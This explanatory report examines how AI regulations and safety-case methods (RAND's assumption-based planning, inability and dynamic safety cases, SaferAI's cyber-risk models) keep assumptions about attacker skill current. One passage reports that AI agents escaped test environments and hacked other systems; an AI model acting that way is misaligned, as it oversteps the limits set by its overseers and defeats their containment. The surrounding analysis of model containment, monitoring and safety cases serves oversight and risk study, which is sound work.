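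The assessment must take account of how long the product will be in use. This should make it harder for a manufacturer to consider only the attackers of the year of sale, since a lawnmower sold in 2028 may still be in use in 2033. The manufacturer must also record weaknesses it learns about and relevant information from other people, and update the assessment "where applicable". It would clearly have to record a report from researchers that an AI agent had found a way into the lawnmower, but it is less clear whether it would have to record a general report that AI has made such attacks easier.

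The Act sets no fixed interval for updating the assessment and does not require manufacturers to describe an attacker. Its main duties, including the duty to update, apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and gives manufacturers 24 hours to send a first warning. These reports could therefore alert a manufacturer that its assessment is out of date well before the Act requires it to keep one.

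### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August.

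On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would mainly concern how the companies contained their models. But serious incidents are also grounds for updating a Model Report, so officials could ask whether the companies reconsidered their assessments after the incidents.

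An outdated assessment does not seem to have been the deciding issue in any public case under these laws. This is weak evidence of how well companies comply, because the Commission has had its powers for only four months and two of the four sets of duties have not begun.

In California only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For any company with these duties, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. New York's limit is also $1 million for a first violation but rises to $3 million for later ones. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This might apply to a company that kept repeating an old conclusion after strong evidence against it had appeared. The company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

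### Fixed dates, events and compliance on paper

| Rules | Fixed dates | Events that require action | Must state when the reasoning lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Six months for model reports, 12 for the framework | New abilities, uses, incidents or evidence | Yes |
| SB 53 | One year for the framework | New or substantially modified model | No |
| RAISE Act | One year for the framework | New or substantially modified model | No |
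| Cyber Resilience Act | None | New information about the product's security | No |

These rules share the usual weaknesses of review dates and triggers. Six months or a year is a long gap at the current pace of AI, and an event can't prompt a review until someone notices it. The rules also let the company judge first whether an event matters.

A company could arguably meet both kinds of duty on paper without ever examining its assumption about attackers' skill. For example, a developer might release a model in January and call the biological risk acceptable because novices in a trial gained little from using it. In April, outside researchers might repeat the trial with the same model and better instructions, and find that far more novices succeed.

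The objection is largely right under the California and New York laws. The yearly review covers the developer's framework, so the developer can reread it, decide that its thresholds are still sensible and change nothing. Because it has not modified the model, it does not have to write a new summary of the risks. A conscientious developer would look at the trial anyway, but these laws do not clearly require it to.

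Under the EU Code, the developer might skip its routine July update on the ground that the model has not changed. The April result would be harder to ignore, because it suggests that the original assessment was inaccurate. The developer could still argue that the participants were unusual or that its safeguards would have stopped them. But it has to update if its January report named a doubling of novices' success as a condition. If the report gave only "a material increase in capabilities", the developer can dispute the need for an update.

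The developer therefore has a reason to choose the vaguer wording, since a precise condition can force it to redo the assessment at an awkward time. State law adds to this incentive because a company can be fined for breaking its own published framework, and a precise trigger is one more commitment it could break.

The AI Office could object, since it sees the full reports and can ask for more evidence, but that takes specialists with enough time to read them closely. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who led its drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also warned that it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier of AI and work out what they meant for the Office.

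## Methods for recording an assumption and the signs that it is failing

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must state the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold, but the Code doesn't explain how to find those conditions or notice when one occurs. Several published methods could help. The oldest comes from military planning. The others date from 2024 and 2025 and were designed for AI models.

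### Assumption-based planning

Around 1990, RAND was helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating current trends into a likely future, which became much less useful after the Soviet bloc collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes RAND's alternative, which starts from an existing plan. Planners list what the plan takes for granted about the future, work out which of those things could change, and decide what to watch and what to do.

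RAND calls an assumption important if its failure would force the organisation to change its plans significantly. Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls such assumptions "load-bearing". The Army's plans depended on its long-range weapons being effective, so that assumption was important. Its expectation that it would fight alongside other nations' forces was not important by this test, because it would have operated in the same way without them, even though it had spent a great deal preparing to fight with them.

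Organisations rarely write such assumptions down. RAND's researchers read the documents on the Army's proposed doctrine, interviewed its drafters and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. In a published sample of nine, the researchers thought only the unstated ones were arguably important. This evidence is limited to one plan, but it suggests that an assessor who reviews only the written assumptions may miss the most important ones.

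An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event within the planning period would make it fail. To find such events, RAND asked 16 analysts and Army officers to imagine that they had just woken from a 30-year sleep and could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before describing the Army's new role. RAND was interested only in the questions, because they showed which changes the experts thought possible and relevant. RAND matched one question, about breakthroughs in weapons technology, with the assumption about long-range weapons.

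Planners look for signposts for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. Signposts for the long-range weapons included demonstrations of technology that could defeat precision guidance or stealth, and the usual delay between a demonstration and a working system would give the Army a rough timetable. Political assumptions were harder to monitor. A workshop looked for a sign that the Army was losing its main role in maintaining global stability, but found no single event that would be conclusive. A fall in the skill needed for an attack is probably closer to the weapons example, because the release of a tool is a definite event that outsiders can date.

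Planners then choose shaping and hedging actions. A shaping action is meant to keep an assumption true or, occasionally, to make it fail. For example, the Army could spend more on research to protect its lead in guidance and stealth. A hedging action prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

Dewar and colleagues use the oil company Shell as an example of hedging. Shell had considered in its planning what would happen if Soviet reforms opened Europe to cheap Soviet gas. It worked to cut the cost of a planned gas platform and avoided buying other oil companies at the high prices of the late 1970s. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

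Few organisations can take every action at once, so planners estimate how much warning they will get and how long each action will take. An action can wait if a signpost will appear early enough, or if the organisation could still act in time after the assumption had failed. Otherwise, it should consider acting now. A carmaker can't safely wait for a signpost if its repairs would reach owners as slowly as Kia's and Hyundai's did.

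### The inability safety case

RAND's method produces a list of assumptions. A safety case arranges assumptions in an argument, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on each one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, drafts such an argument about hacking.

Their template is for an "inability" argument, in which the developer claims that a model could not give dangerous help even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the same idea more briefly. In that sketch, the developer sets red lines for several dangerous abilities and presents evidence that the model has not crossed them.

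Goemans and colleagues break the main claim into narrower ones until test results can support them.

| Part of the argument | What the developer claims |
|---|---|
| Overall risk | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Kinds of attack | Neither familiar nor novel kinds of attack with the model pose such a risk |
| Risk model | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to a higher class of attacker for finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure |
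| Practice tasks | The model cannot bring a non-expert up to the higher class's score on CTF tasks |
| Test results | The model's results stayed below that score, and the testers got its best performance |

A full safety case would need similar claims for other attackers, methods and targets. Goemans and colleagues count something as uplift only if it moves an attacker into a higher class, so a model that made non-experts twice as good at hacking but left them just below the next class would pass this test.

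The template also includes "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. For example, testers whose company wants to release a model may choose tasks the model does badly on. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may not know which ones to test. A company also has strong reasons not to withdraw a model from sale. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside review of the tasks and cooperation with national security agencies, but they leave some defeaters for the developer to answer.

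### Premises about attackers in the template

The developer's argument about what a model can't do depends on premises about people, some of which are in the template's definitions. A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has little or no knowledge of security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks for the operation. A cybersecurity apprentice, the next class up, has one to three years of professional experience. AISI's apprentice-level tasks need less than a year of experience, so a model that passes them may still fall short of the template's apprentice.

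Another premise is the score that separates one class from the next. To set it, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. Suppose they believe that non-experts solve 20 per cent of the tasks and apprentices 40 per cent. A model that raises non-experts to 35 per cent passes. If apprentices really solve only 30 per cent, the same model should have failed, even though nobody made a mistake in testing it.

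Goemans and colleagues recommend measuring these scores in experiments with people, but warn that volunteers may not have a real attacker's motives or constraints. They set no date for repeating the measurements, so the scores can go out of date like any other baseline.

The template also relies on the easiest attacks to judge the rest. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated abilities. If a model can't help with those, they consider it unlikely to be of high concern elsewhere. This is doubtful given Cisco Talos's later finding that skilled attackers achieved far more with AI than unskilled ones. A model that can't turn a data analyst into an apprentice might still save an expert weeks of work. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, which is that their idea of uplift doesn't cover larger or more frequent attacks.

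By late 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra were too capable at hacking for their developers to use the inability argument, so those developers have to argue from their safeguards instead. They then have to judge how much expertise someone needs to get past the safeguards, and this becomes the assumption about skill. Developers of weaker models can still use the inability argument.

### Dynamic safety cases

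Goemans and colleagues expect developers to monitor how people use a released model and how attacks are changing, follow a written procedure for revising the safety case, and have an emergency plan for taking the model offline. For downloadable models, which nobody can withdraw after release, they suggest a more future-proof argument from the start.

The template uses this monitoring mainly to support the claim about novel attacks, which nobody can test in advance. The revision procedure should also cover wider changes in the threat, but the template doesn't link any observation to the scores for non-experts and apprentices. A new study of novices would lead to a revision only if someone noticed it and remembered that the argument depended on an old one.

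Carlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases in 2024 to make such links explicit. A developer connects the claims in the argument to indicators, and a changed reading flags the argument for review. For example, a developer could link the claim about non-experts to the results of the latest trial with novices. If the next trial found much higher success, the claim would be flagged even if the person who wrote it had left the company. The indicator resembles one of RAND's signposts but is attached to a specific claim. The developer still has to decide what the new reading means.

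Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that engineers in other industries update a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. Safety engineers call a case that is filed away after approval "shelf-ware". The three researchers argue that AI safety cases concentrate too much on the decision to release a model. They want developers to also include earlier decisions, such as changes to training that limit what a model learns about weapons.

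Feakins and colleagues also describe two ordinary tools that would help with outdated assumptions. A hazard log records each danger and can assign the work of reducing it. A "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The National Academies' 2018 list of biological developments to monitor had no such owner once the committee disbanded.

### SaferAI's risk models

The claims in the inability template are either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, tries to estimate how much damage AI adds. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each of which describes one kind of attack on one kind of target. Each also names the attacker's level on RAND's scale from OC1 to OC5. They calculate the expected damage in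 a year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. Now suppose AI increases the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to 15 and the chance of success to 6 per cent. The expected damage more than doubles, to $21.6 million a year, although no single factor rose by more than half.

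An attacker has to complete a series of steps, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. The researchers take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. If an attack has seven steps and each works 80 per cent of the time, the whole attack works about 21 per cent of the time. Raising each step to 90 per cent raises the chance of overall success to about 48 per cent. Modest help at many steps can therefore increase an attacker's chance of success more than a lot of help at one step.

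Murray and colleagues first use historical data and expert review to estimate each factor for a baseline without AI. They then estimate how the factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a particular test task. The tasks come from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. An analyst can then look up a new model's test results and read off an estimate of the risk.

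### A ransomware scenario

In the scenario SaferAI studied most closely, a criminal group at level OC3 breaks into a small company through software exposed to the internet, steals its data, locks its files and demands payment. The researchers invited 43 security experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted.

The model has ten factors, and the experts considered five levels of AI ability for each, so every expert made 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence in that range and their reasons. The experts then discussed their differences in an online workshop and made all the estimates again.

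The researchers combined the experts' answers using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. In each round, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the damage. This produces a spread of possible outcomes. Because each round uses only one expert, the computer never combines one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's of their success.

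The researchers calculated the damage for two levels of AI. The lower level represented the best systems of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks and the best result on BountyBench was 12.5 per cent. The higher level was a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both tests.

Nine busy experts can't do this for every scenario, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

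The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this is little reason to trust them, because all five were the same AI model. They also sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI system that could solve harder tasks. This makes little sense because the researchers had told them that such a system could solve the easier tasks too. The human experts avoided this overall, perhaps because they saw all the tasks side by side, but nobody knows which group's estimates were closer to the truth.

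The human experts' estimates also had problems. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range, but some experts did this consistently and others hardly at all. The correlation between a guess's distance from the others and the width of its range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

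Estimates this far apart are arguably not worth much, and the researchers themselves advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They argue, however, that numbers show where experts disagree, while words such as "significant" hide it. Murray and colleagues add in their methodology paper that if a model predicts ten times the damage and nothing of the kind appears, analysts will know to review it. That is a good reason to publish the numbers, but victims often keep attacks quiet and there is little data on failed attempts, so analysts are likely to notice only large errors.

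### Uplift and the attacker's level

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models showed a higher risk with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. The largest increase was for phishing by OC1 attackers, the least capable. Beyond that, the researchers found no clear relationship between an attacker's capability and the increase in risk.

The evidence for this finding is weak. Eight of the nine scenarios rely only on simulated experts. The scenarios also differ in their targets and methods, which could hide a real relationship. Neither test measures the main skill in phishing, the ability to write a deceptive message, so the phishing result depends on indirect indicators.

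In the other two scenarios, espionage by OC5 states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the models showed AI reducing the risk. The simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 might mislead or slow down such attackers. The researchers also found a statistical cause. They calculate the average of an uncertain quantity as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose the most likely value without AI is 100, with a range of 50 to 500, which gives an average of about 158. If a simulated expert also answers 100 for attackers with AI, but with a range of 80 to 120, the average drops to 100. That is a fall of more than a third, although the best guess is the same. So these two results are poor evidence that AI makes spies or ransomware groups less dangerous.

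The estimated effect of the number of attempts per attacker already looks doubtful. This factor was not the largest cause of the change in risk in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would attract the police and need more infrastructure, but one group's rapid attacks with the free agent Artex in October 2026 suggest otherwise. Since the models treat attempts as a separate factor, an analyst could revise it without changing the others.

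The models also assume that attackers can use the AI without any safeguards and that defenders do not improve their protections in response. Safeguards and improved protections would both reduce the risk.

### Indicators that stop moving

SaferAI's risk estimates stop at the hardest task in each test, so once a model can solve those tasks, a much more capable successor would get the same estimate. Models had saturated AISI's longest hacking tasks by May 2026 and have improved considerably since, so the leading ones have probably come close to the top of Cybench too.

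The researchers chose tests on which scores could still rise in 2025, and they expect to adapt, retire and replace their models as crime changes. They can also switch to harder tests, but each new test requires new estimates for every scenario, which take experts weeks or months to produce. Simulated experts would be much faster, if they can be made more reliable.

A dynamic safety case has the same weakness if its indicator is a test score. A score that stays at 100 per cent never triggers a warning, and a reader could mistake a test that has reached its limit for a stable risk.

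### Arguments written to reassure

A developer writing a safety case sets out to show that its system is safe, which may encourage it to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for their "epistemic effects", meaning their influence on what people believe. He thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead.

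Safety engineers have long worried similarly about "paper safety", in which a document simply confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This is a fair defence of the method, but a company that chooses the tests, writes the argument and profits from the release still has an incentive to produce paper safety, and can do so with any method.

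Some AI researchers have suggested that reviewers should also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These objections are a reason for caution, but a risk case might be more useful in AI, where outsiders have fewer established standards to check a developer against.

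Feakins and colleagues also criticise the inability template, in which the developer supports the claim about novel attacks directly with evidence of monitoring, without arguing why that evidence is enough. They object more generally to calling a system safe because tests found nothing wrong. They write that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because test flights didn't crash. This comparison weakens an inability argument less than others, since testing is a natural way to find out what a model can't do, but it applies fully once a developer relies on safeguards.

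### Assumptions that nobody listed

None of these methods can warn about an assumption that nobody recorded. According to RAND's page on Dewar's book, many unwelcome surprises come from assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Dewar explains that this can happen because a plan works, so people stop discussing the reasons for it and lose sight of the original assumptions as it becomes routine.

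Dewar and colleagues accept that planners can never know whether they have found every important assumption. They advise repeating the exercise in each planning cycle and keeping earlier assumptions on the list. They think people from outside the organisation may be better than insiders at imagining what might change. Dewar recommends giving newcomers the list with a note that these are all the planners could think of, because a fresh reader often adds an assumption that seems obvious.

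The AI methods have the same gap. Goemans and colleagues include claims that the developer has considered every relevant aspect of the test tasks and every main reason why a model might underperform, but leave both as assumptions without evidence. They describe uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete as perhaps the central difficulty for AI safety cases.

SaferAI's researchers made an assumption about attacker skill before calculating any estimates. To keep the number of scenarios manageable, they removed those they considered unrealistic, such as an OC1 attacker targeting critical infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues used almost the same combination, a technical non-expert targeting critical infrastructure, as the main example in their template. An analyst who relied only on SaferAI's nine scenarios would have no estimate for that combination.

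Adding the scenario would not be simple, because the method multiplies a baseline. If no beginner has ever tried a certain attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and it stays zero whatever the uplift. The researchers acknowledge this and say such cases need a different approach. The limitation is serious for studying attacker skill, because attacks that nobody attempts for lack of expertise are the ones that could change most if they required less skill.

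### Use in practice

Safety cases have long been used outside AI. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and by 2014 about three-quarters of UK military aircraft had one written in a standard graphical notation. In AI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frameworks, and OpenAI published early guidelines for them in September 2026. AISI's researchers have produced sketches and templates. Goemans and colleagues call their template a proof of concept, and it doesn't describe a real model.

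Dynamic safety cases and SaferAI's risk models also seem to remain proposals. No developer appears to have said publicly that it based a model release decision on either method.

Assumption-based planning has been the most widely used of the four methods. By 2002, according to Dewar, its users included all the main US armed services, at least two foreign militaries, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company. Its benefits are hard to measure because many of these applications were confidential and nobody can count the surprises that a plan avoided. In 1993, Dewar and colleagues proposed judging the method by whether planners found it useful, but this is a weak test.

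Dewar gives a modest example of success. In late 2000 his team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised but agreed that the company should consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished considering one.
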